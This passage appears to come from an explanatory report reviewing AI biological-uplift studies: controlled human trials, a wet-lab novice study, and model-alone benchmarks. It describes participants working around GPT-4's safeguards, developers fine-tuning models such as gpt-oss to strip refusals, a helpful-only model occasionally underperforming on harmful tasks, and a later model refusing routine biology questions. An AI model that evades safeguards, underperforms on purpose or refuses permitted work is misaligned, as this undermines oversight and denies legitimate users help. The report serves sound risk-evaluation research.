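None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI compared the arms on every measure, for each task and each group, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. The correction makes false positives less likely but real effects harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects anyway.

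In a footnote, the company added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. That does not make the result positive, because researchers who run many tests can often find one that would have been significant on its own. But total accuracy is an obvious measure to choose in advance. The trial is better described as inconclusive, with some signs of a modest benefit, than as evidence that GPT-4 did not help.

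On almost every task, more people reached an accuracy of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, although this difference was not significant either. GPT-4 did not make answers more innovative, save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI pointed out that the gain in completeness may come partly from writing style, because language models write long, detailed answers, while people using a search engine do not always write down every detail they find.

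Some features of the trial probably reduced the measured benefit. GPT-4 had no web browsing or data analysis tools, and a few people in the treatment arms never used it. OpenAI kept these people in the analysis because real attackers might also overlook a useful tool.

### Experts, students and the versions they used

The experts' gain in accuracy was about three and a half times that of the students, but only the experts had the helpful-only research version of the model. OpenAI considered that version too sensitive for anyone except vetted experts, who used it at a secure site with their phones confiscated. The students used a version equivalent to gpt-4-0613, which OpenAI's customers could use through its API. Because no experts used the standard model and no students used the helpful-only one, it is impossible to tell whether expertise or the model version produced the larger gain.

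Refusals did take up some of the students' time. OpenAI noticed them trying to work around GPT-4's safeguards, even though their training had covered common jailbreaks. It is unclear how often they met a refusal. A search for typical refusal wording found matches in 30 of the students' conversations (about 10%) and 3 of the experts' (about 1%). When OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for refusals instead, it flagged 28 responses among the students and 17 among the experts. Both methods also counted some technical errors, which looked like refusals in the logs. If the second count is more accurate, refusals may explain less of the gap than the first count suggests.

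The two versions also differed in ways that had little to do with safety. In a small sample of conversations, the research-only model wrote longer lists (18 items versus 10 in one example), gave more statistics and cited sources more readily, some of them invented. Longer lists might raise a completeness score even on questions the standard model would have answered. The difference between the experts' gain and the students' gain therefore does not isolate the effect of removing refusals.

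OpenAI warned that the public versions of GPT-4 had additional safeguards, so the experts' uplift was "not necessarily something we would see with public models". It also suggested that its use of a research-only version might help explain why its conclusion differed from the RAND study's, whose teams used public models. The students' gain of 0.25 is the trial's only estimate for a version that ordinary customers could use, and it is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a noticeable one.

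The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended for a novice group, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from their scores. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 raised the students' scores to the level of experts who had only the internet. This is a reason to take the standard model's help seriously even though the average gain was small.

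### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic has run several controlled trials comparing people who planned with Claude's help to people who used only the internet. In a trial described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and two other groups also had Claude "with safeguards removed". Anthropic's general account of its methods indicates that this meant a helpful-only model where one was available.

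Graders at the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group's plans an average score of 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 1.70 and 2.53 times the control average. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the finished model, so the trial may have understated how much Sonnet 4 helps. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and even the novices who used Opus 4 did not write one that would have succeeded without changes.

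Anthropic treated a ratio of 5, or a raw gain of 0.8, as a sign of significant additional risk. Neither was possible because the control group scored 25%. Even a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4 and, if raw gain means the difference between average scores, a gain of 0.75. Anthropic still considered the Opus 4 result close enough to its limits that it could not rule out needing stronger safeguards.

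### Protocols for a difficult virus

Anthropic also gave people with PhDs in biology the harder task of writing a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures it contained, any one of which would probably have made it unworkable. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports the results for three models. Anthropic compared each model's group with the control group from the same trial.

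| Model | Average score | Ratio to control | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the average score of participants with the model rose by about a third, but the ratio to the control group's score hardly changed. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and the extra time helped the control group as well. Dividing the scores by the ratios gives control averages of about 0.27 for the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 for the Opus 4.5 trial. The difference between people with and without the model grew from about 0.22 to about 0.33, and the ratios don't show most of this increase. In its description of the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic does not specify whether participants had a helpful-only model or one that could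 refuse.

For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic specified that participants used a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot. Automated tests suggested that this version was about as capable as the released model in the relevant areas. Twelve people used it, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet-only group and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic added that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out, because this kind of laboratory work is difficult for experts too.

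The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison with the internet. Anthropic labelled the Mythos Preview version helpful-only but did not say the same of Opus 4.6, so refusals might account for part of the gap. Opus 4.6 also did worse than the older Opus 4.5, whose users averaged 5.6 critical failures according to the same card. Weaker virology knowledge is unlikely to explain this. Participants using Opus 4.6 had three days rather than four to do their 16 hours of work, and with ten people in a group, chance could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

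Secondary accounts disagree about the average scores in the Mythos Preview trial. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group. Another account gives 0.37 for the control group and 0.64 for the people using Mythos Preview. If 0.64 is right, the ratio is about 2.4 with the lower control score and 1.7 with the higher one. Only the first is above 2, a level Anthropic had treated as an important warning sign in the Opus 4.5 trial. The counts of critical failures are a safer basis for comparison because Anthropic states them in words.

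Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, using additional tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols biologists wrote with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including this model-alone condition, and the result suggests that the biologists' training added little on average to what the model could write by itself. Participants may have gained mainly by adopting the model's output, in which case someone with less training might have gained nearly as much. Anthropic did not test that, and a less experienced person might notice fewer of the model's mistakes.

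### Teams, chemists and smaller control groups

Anthropic's more recent trials have moved towards open-ended plans for catastrophic attacks, and uplift has become harder to calculate from them. Ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to develop such a plan. Outside experts judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They also found that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic described no internet-only comparison group, so the verdict on uplift rests on the experts' opinion of how much the model contributed.

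For Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic assembled five teams, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic again described no control group. In a separate trial on new chemical weapons, Anthropic gave seven PhD chemists the model and a control group of three only the internet. It reported significant uplift over the control group and judged the resulting plans plausible on paper, but found unsolved problems in scaling them up. With only three chemists in the control group, one unusually weak or strong member could change the comparison considerably.

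Participants in these trials generally used a helpful-only version of an earlier Mythos 5 snapshot. Anthropic expected it to be about as capable as the finished model but did not compare the two directly. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but did not think this significantly affected its conclusions. Still, participants may not have seen everything the model could do.

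The strongest sign of expert-level help came from an exercise on a defensive problem. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for it because the company did not expect refusals to lower performance. Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

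All six teams had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and did not measure what either group would have achieved without it. The graders also only estimated the time saved. Still, the generalists' success is hard to explain unless the model made up for much of the specialist knowledge they lacked, and they needed no jailbreak to get that help. If some of the same skills would be useful in a harmful project, refusing harmful requests would not stop people from acquiring those skills through harmless ones.

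*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's later assessment of chemical and biological risk, encouraged the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants. This is good advice because the control groups had only six and three people, and groups that small make it hard to distinguish a moderate increase in danger from ordinary variation between participants. The models have also improved faster than the trials have grown.

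### Trials of open-weight models

Which version a trial tests matters even more when a developer plans to release a model's weights, since anyone with enough skill can then retrain it. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. Meta reported no significant uplift, but it did not publish the scores or say whether it had removed the model's refusals. If it had not, the result could reflect either the refusals or limits in the model's knowledge, and removing Llama 2's refusals had cost only a few hundred dollars.

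Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available, and had no internet-only group. Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, wanted to know whether releasing its model would add to the risk from existing open models, so comparing it with another model made sense. But the result cannot show how much either model improves on a search engine.

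The 20 participants had at most an undergraduate education and no background in science or engineering. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only their assigned model. An expert then checked each plan for 14 elements that a successful protocol would need.

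People with Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and people with Beam averaged 0.4, but most participants in both groups scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. The evidence that Beam is safer therefore comes almost entirely from one participant, and Reflection acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant.

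Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. This is fairly convincing for a typical participant, even without an internet-only group. If zero is the lowest possible score, Beam cannot have raised the average by more than 0.4 points. The conclusion is less convincing for exceptional participants. One of the ten people using Kimi K3 got much further than everyone else in the trial, and a group of ten is too small to show whether that was a fluke or how often it would happen among more users.

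Reflection did not say whether the Beam version in the trial had its refusal training in place. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. The two models scored almost the same on tests of practical virology knowledge. If the trial version also refused many requests, Beam's lower score in the trial may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. The refusals would then offer little protection once someone had downloaded the weights and trained the model to stop refusing.

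## Laboratory trials with safety classifiers switched off

Graders can count the mistakes in a written protocol, but they can't tell from it whether the writer could keep a dish of cells alive. Keeping cells alive takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. In a wet-lab uplift study, participants use real equipment and hand in samples, which pass or fail.

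*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers, most of whom worked at the non-profit Active Site, gave about half of 153 novices the leading models of the time with safety classifiers switched off, and gave the rest only the internet. They found no significant difference in how many completed the main tasks. Some readers took this as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, and others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

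### Eight weeks at the bench

Participants in the trial had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but they were not typical of the general public. About 81% were undergraduates, half had a background in biological subjects, and those who took a reasoning test at the end scored about one standard deviation above the general population.

Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that no one could combine the results into anything dangerous.

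Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They worked without human help and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned. The 77 people in the model arm could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 from the start and GPT-5 from August. The 76 people in the control arm worked behind firewalls that blocked AI tools. Four of them admitted to using such tools occasionally anyway, but excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

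### What the researchers removed

Hong and colleagues state twice that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled", but they never call the models helpful-only or describe any change to refusal training. Participants therefore probably used models that had their classifiers off but could still refuse requests. The researchers also do not specify which models normally had a biological classifier, so some may have had none to switch off.

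The researchers do not mention any refusals by the models in the results or appendices, though some may have occurred. The appendices cover how much participants used each company's models, how many images they uploaded and how many attempts they needed, but do not count refusals. The researchers could have counted them from the transcripts, which they had.

Even so, refusals were probably a minor obstacle. Growing cells and assembling DNA are routine work in biology laboratories, and nobody in the trial had to ask about a dangerous virus. Anyone who was refused could ask another company's model the same question.

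Classifiers might have made more difference, because they sometimes block harmless biology. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking at least six model configurations about a routine technique for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and all the open-weight models answered. The researcher had seen an earlier Claude model refuse elementary questions about DNA the same week it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. These are anecdotes about later models, but interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that safeguards often restrict beneficial work.

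The safety classifiers might have blocked some harmless help, so switching them off gave the models a better chance to be useful to participants. But the trial could not measure how well safeguards protect against plainly dangerous requests, because the tasks did not require participants to make any.

### The main result

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit from the models (one-sided p = 0.759). Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher completion rate.

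The table gives the results for each task. The percentages for tasks other than cell culture are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
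| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The strongest evidence of a real benefit comes from cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes but did not correct for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125, so the result is suggestive at best.

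The laboratory results still contrast sharply with those of the written tests, where Zhang and colleagues found a large gain when novices used public models from about the same period to answer laboratory questions.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They estimated from pilot simulations that participants with only the internet would have a 53% chance of succeeding at cell culture, 58.5% at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production. If success at each task were independent of the others, about 13% would complete all three. The researchers assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, which raised the estimate to 18.8%. They expected 40.4% of the model arm to complete all three. With about 75 people in each arm, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that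 difference.

The actual success rates for DNA assembly and virus production in the control arm were less than a third of those estimates. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

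Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means something like the doubling from 18.8% to 40.4% that the researchers had planned for, but the result does not show that the models had no effect.

Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It treats the effects on different tasks as related, so each task's result informs the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

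The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. They say it likely rules out effects above 2.6-fold on a typical task, but an effect just under that limit would still be large. If 20% of people succeed at a task unaided, a 2.6-fold increase would mean that 52% succeed with a model.

### Getting further without finishing

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model arm completed each of the steps except the final step of DNA assembly. In a separate analysis of how far each person got on each task, the estimated probability that models helped ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across tasks.

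The result of 21 out of 22 is less conclusive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an arm that leads at the start tends to stay ahead. The first step of each task was also just to begin it. On the preregistered intermediate milestone for virus production, the arms were nearly equal (13.0% with models and 13.2% without).

Still, helping more people start and get further could matter outside the trial, because an attacker does not have to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, but they did not follow participants long enough to test this.

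### From clumsy hands to bad advice

Participants with access to the models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

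Hong and colleagues offered two explanations, which could both be true. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Some participants may also have been poor at getting useful answers from the models, despite their training. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

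*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, quantified this for one task. It examined the chats and laboratory notebooks of the people who had used models for DNA assembly. Before doing any work by hand, these participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer.

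Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everyone by what they used in their last attempt, because many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The original coding had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials as having requested the correct ones. Since only 12 went on to succeed, this made it look as though most of the others had known what to do and lacked the practical skill to do it.

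| Participants with models | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the correct materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | Not separated | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable approach | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, the original coding attributed only four failures to the wrong materials, so the other 44 people seemed to have failed later. After the recoding, 31 had used the wrong materials or method, and only 17 had failed with an approach that could have worked. Most of these failures therefore began with a bad decision that better advice could have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and performed poorly on badly written prompts. Participants who left out information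 the models needed may be partly to blame.

The 41% figure is an upper estimate of how well this group could do the practical work. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful, and some of the 31 would have failed at the bench even with the right materials. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, the model arm's success rate would have been 32% (about 25 people), compared with 18.4% in the control arm. That would be a sizeable gain on one task, although most people would still have failed. The recoded counts cover only the model arm, so they don't show whether people using the internet alone made the same mistakes as often.

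Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. A better chatbot can prevent failures caused by bad advice, though it might do little about those caused by a lack of manual skill. The trial's null result is therefore weaker evidence about current models than it first appeared, but this does not show that novices would now succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this part of the task partly because they expected models to be useful for it, and better advice on choosing DNA does not give novices the skill to keep cells free of contamination.

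Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models were already on sale. This delay is hard to avoid. A co-author's reflections on the trial, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), include the point that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

### A ten-person pilot

A smaller study had the opposite problem, a task that was too easy. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model to which OpenAI provided access. The researchers encouraged this second group to use the model's "deep research" mode. They mention no changes to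 its safeguards, so they probably tested the ordinary model, and they report no refusals.

The task was to get harmless laboratory bacteria to produce a particular protein over three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four and three. A final laboratory test confirmed the protein for only three people with ChatGPT and two without.

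Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to shrink any gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the results consistent with uplift but acknowledged that the study was too small for statistical significance. Their observations of how participants used the models are more useful than the comparison between groups. An earlier version of ChatGPT with video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

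The red-button episode gave the researchers the idea that a model might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This would let safeguards affect even ordinary skills, but it would also obstruct students who need help with equipment such as a centrifuge.

Based on their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended a task that few or no people in the control arm can complete. But in the Active Site trial by Hong and colleagues, success was so rare that even 153 participants were too few. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommended letting people attempt each part of a task even if they failed the one before. That would have helped more, because participants in the trial had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus.

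### Are novices the right people to test?

Hong and colleagues tested novices to find out whether models could give dangerous skills to people who lack them. Models had already outscored experts on some written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR, but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. Novices far outnumber trained virologists, so even a small rise in novices' success rate could add many capable people.

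Critics of this approach reply that a trained biologist is more dangerous to begin with and may gain more from a model. An expert knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills that novices lack. If novices in the trial struggled mainly because they could not recognise bad advice, the same models might have helped an expert considerably. These critics think researchers should start with the people most likely to carry out an attack, and that a null result for undergraduates offers little reassurance. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that differences in expertise may explain why trained researchers have benefited from AI in other studies.

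In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing with colleagues at SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so policymakers should not rely on inexperience to stop an attacker. If they are right, the results for individual skills in Hong and colleagues' trial may matter more than how few participants completed the whole sequence. More than half of the control arm learned to grow cells without a model, and five of its 76 members completed every core task. Both figures suggest that inexperience is a weaker barrier than many people assume, with or without AI.

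Testing experts would be harder. Trained biologists would find cell culture routine, so nearly everyone in both arms might pass. A task hard enough to show a difference between the arms could be uncomfortably close to dangerous work. Anthropic has avoided this problem by having biologists write protocols instead, but those trials don't include laboratory work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample of attackers is probably impossible to recruit, and would rather study how different people use a model and where it helps or misleads them. This would help in designing safeguards, but it would not settle whom to worry about first. Researchers can use novice trials to estimate whether AI enlarges the pool of people who could attempt an attack, and expert trials to estimate whether it makes the existing pool more capable. Novices were a reasonable choice for the first question.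 For the second, the obvious next choice would be people with some bench experience but no training in virology, who could catch some of a model's mistakes but would still need its help.

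## Tests of the model alone, with safeguards removed

Trials with human participants take months, and newer models were already on sale by the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory results. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs faster evidence, so it tests the model alone on questions or tasks. These tests are easy to repeat on each new version. But if the model refuses some questions, its score reflects those refusals as well as its ability to answer.

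### How refusals distort a score

Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions in a test but refuses 30, including 25 of those 60. It attempts the other 70 and gets 35 right. Its score is 35% if refusals count as errors and 50% if refused questions are excluded. Both scores understate the 60% it could have achieved without refusing.

Dropping the refused questions gives an accurate score only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. In this example, the model could have correctly answered 83% of the questions it refused but got only half of those it attempted right, so dropping the refusals understates its score. Dropping them can also overstate the score. If the model could have answered only 5 of the 30 refused questions, its true score would be 40%, but dropping them would still give 50%. The evaluator can't tell the two cases apart, because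 both produce the same 30 refusals.

A more cautious evaluator can count every refusal as correct, which gives 65% here. OpenAI published scores calculated this way for GPT-6 Astra, alongside the raw scores, on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The table also shows scores with refusals excluded, which can be calculated from the other two if the refused questions earned no credit. The thresholds are based on how human experts performed.

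| Test | Refusals as errors | Refusals dropped | Refusals as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit knowledge test is the only one where the scoring of refusals determines whether Astra reaches the threshold. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that it refused or did not fully answer. Astra would have needed to know at least 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold, and the scores cannot show whether it did. OpenAI assumed Astra knew all 16 and treated the threshold as passed. This assumption probably did not affect OpenAI's overall classification,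 because Astra passed two of the other thresholds even with refusals marked as errors.

If a test counts refusals as correct, a model can raise its score by refusing more, and one that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI reported that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributed the largest jumps in its scores mostly to safety training. A reader who compared only the adjusted scores across models could mistake more refusals for greater biological skill.

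Evaluators have not settled on one method. SecureBio dropped refused questions from its main Astra scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues marked them as zero.

Correcting a score for refusals doesn't help when the model refuses every question. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to release, on long-answer questions about making a biological weapon. It scored zero because it refused to comply, so the score showed almost nothing about what it knew. The researchers put human experts at about 20%. Dropping the refusals would leave no questions to score, and counting them as correct would give 100%. After OpenAI stopped the model from refusing and trained it further in biology, it outscored the experts.

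### How developers make a version that does not refuse

A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns from a huge collection of text. Later stages of training teach it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse certain requests. A developer can make a helpful-only version by leaving out the refusal training, or by training a nearly finished model further until it stops refusing. OpenAI used the second method with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues reported that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and that the model could maintain its performance on general benchmarks, including one of graduate-level science questions.

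The version without safeguards may differ in capability from the released model, for example because the developer made it from an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). Anthropic did this for its planning trials with Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

Differences in later training can also change a model's skills, which may explain the mixed results for the two versions of Astra on protein mutations and virus entry. In a third test, the helpful-only version was better than the ordinary one at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve (an error of 12.58 compared with 13.13). Neither version came close to OpenAI's threshold on any of the three tests, so the choice of version didn't affect the verdict, though it could if scores were near a threshold. OpenAI reported the better result in its tables, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating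 a danger.

A model that can search the web or run code may solve problems that it could not solve from memory. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the retrained gpt-oss model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser. An evaluator who compared that model with a released version that had no browser would measure the combined effect of both changes.

Results in a single system card can come from different versions of a model. For its High threshold in biology, which concerns help that would let a novice create a known threat, OpenAI published Astra's ordinary scores with an adjustment for refusals. For most tests of its Critical threshold, which concerns help for experts with novel threats or a model completing the whole process unaided, it also published scores for a helpful-only version. SecureBio used a helpful-only checkpoint for some longer tasks, including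 reproducing biological AI models from published papers. On that task, Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's headline virology score of 57.8% came from a different version of Astra, a pre-release checkpoint that could refuse.

Developers can also change a model in response to a test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning trial with 527 non-experts in which a pre-release Amazon model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at that problem and updated its content moderation, and the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. The retest is good evidence about the protected model but weaker evidence that the model had lost the knowledge, since a model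 that has learned to withhold an answer may still have it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Wallace and colleagues objected that developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused harmful requests, even though an attacker could train the model to stop refusing. They wanted to know how dangerous a determined adversary could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, and whether the modified model would be more dangerous than other models already available.

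OpenAI staff imagined an adversary who has expertise in machine learning and can spend millions of dollars on computing power, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, they took the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with about 120 billion parameters, and used adversarial fine-tuning to remove its refusals and make separate versions as capable as possible in each field.

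In biology, they compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. The helpful-only version stood in for what someone might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from other developers.

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four further tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and only slightly beat DeepSeek on errors in published protocols. The only statistically significant lead the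 researchers reported was on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was already ahead before the retraining.

Retraining achieved much less in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models could break into the simulated computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability. Most of its failures were ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging how long a program would take to run or abandoning a promising approach too early.

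OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI released the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological help available from open models but would not significantly advance it.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the most obvious flaw in the comparison biased the result against the company. The researchers did not retrain the other open-weight models, so they underestimated how dangerous an adversary could make them. The comparison therefore overstated how much gpt-oss added to existing risk, which strengthens the finding that it added little.

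The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below High, and by then it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The tests involved no human participants, and most used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. A small difference in benchmark scores does not show how much more a novice could do with one model than with another.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of releases that each add a small marginal risk could raise the total to a dangerous level, and they recommended assessing absolute risk as well. Their results describe open models as of August 2025, and the field has advanced since. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

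### Why the score is still a lower bound

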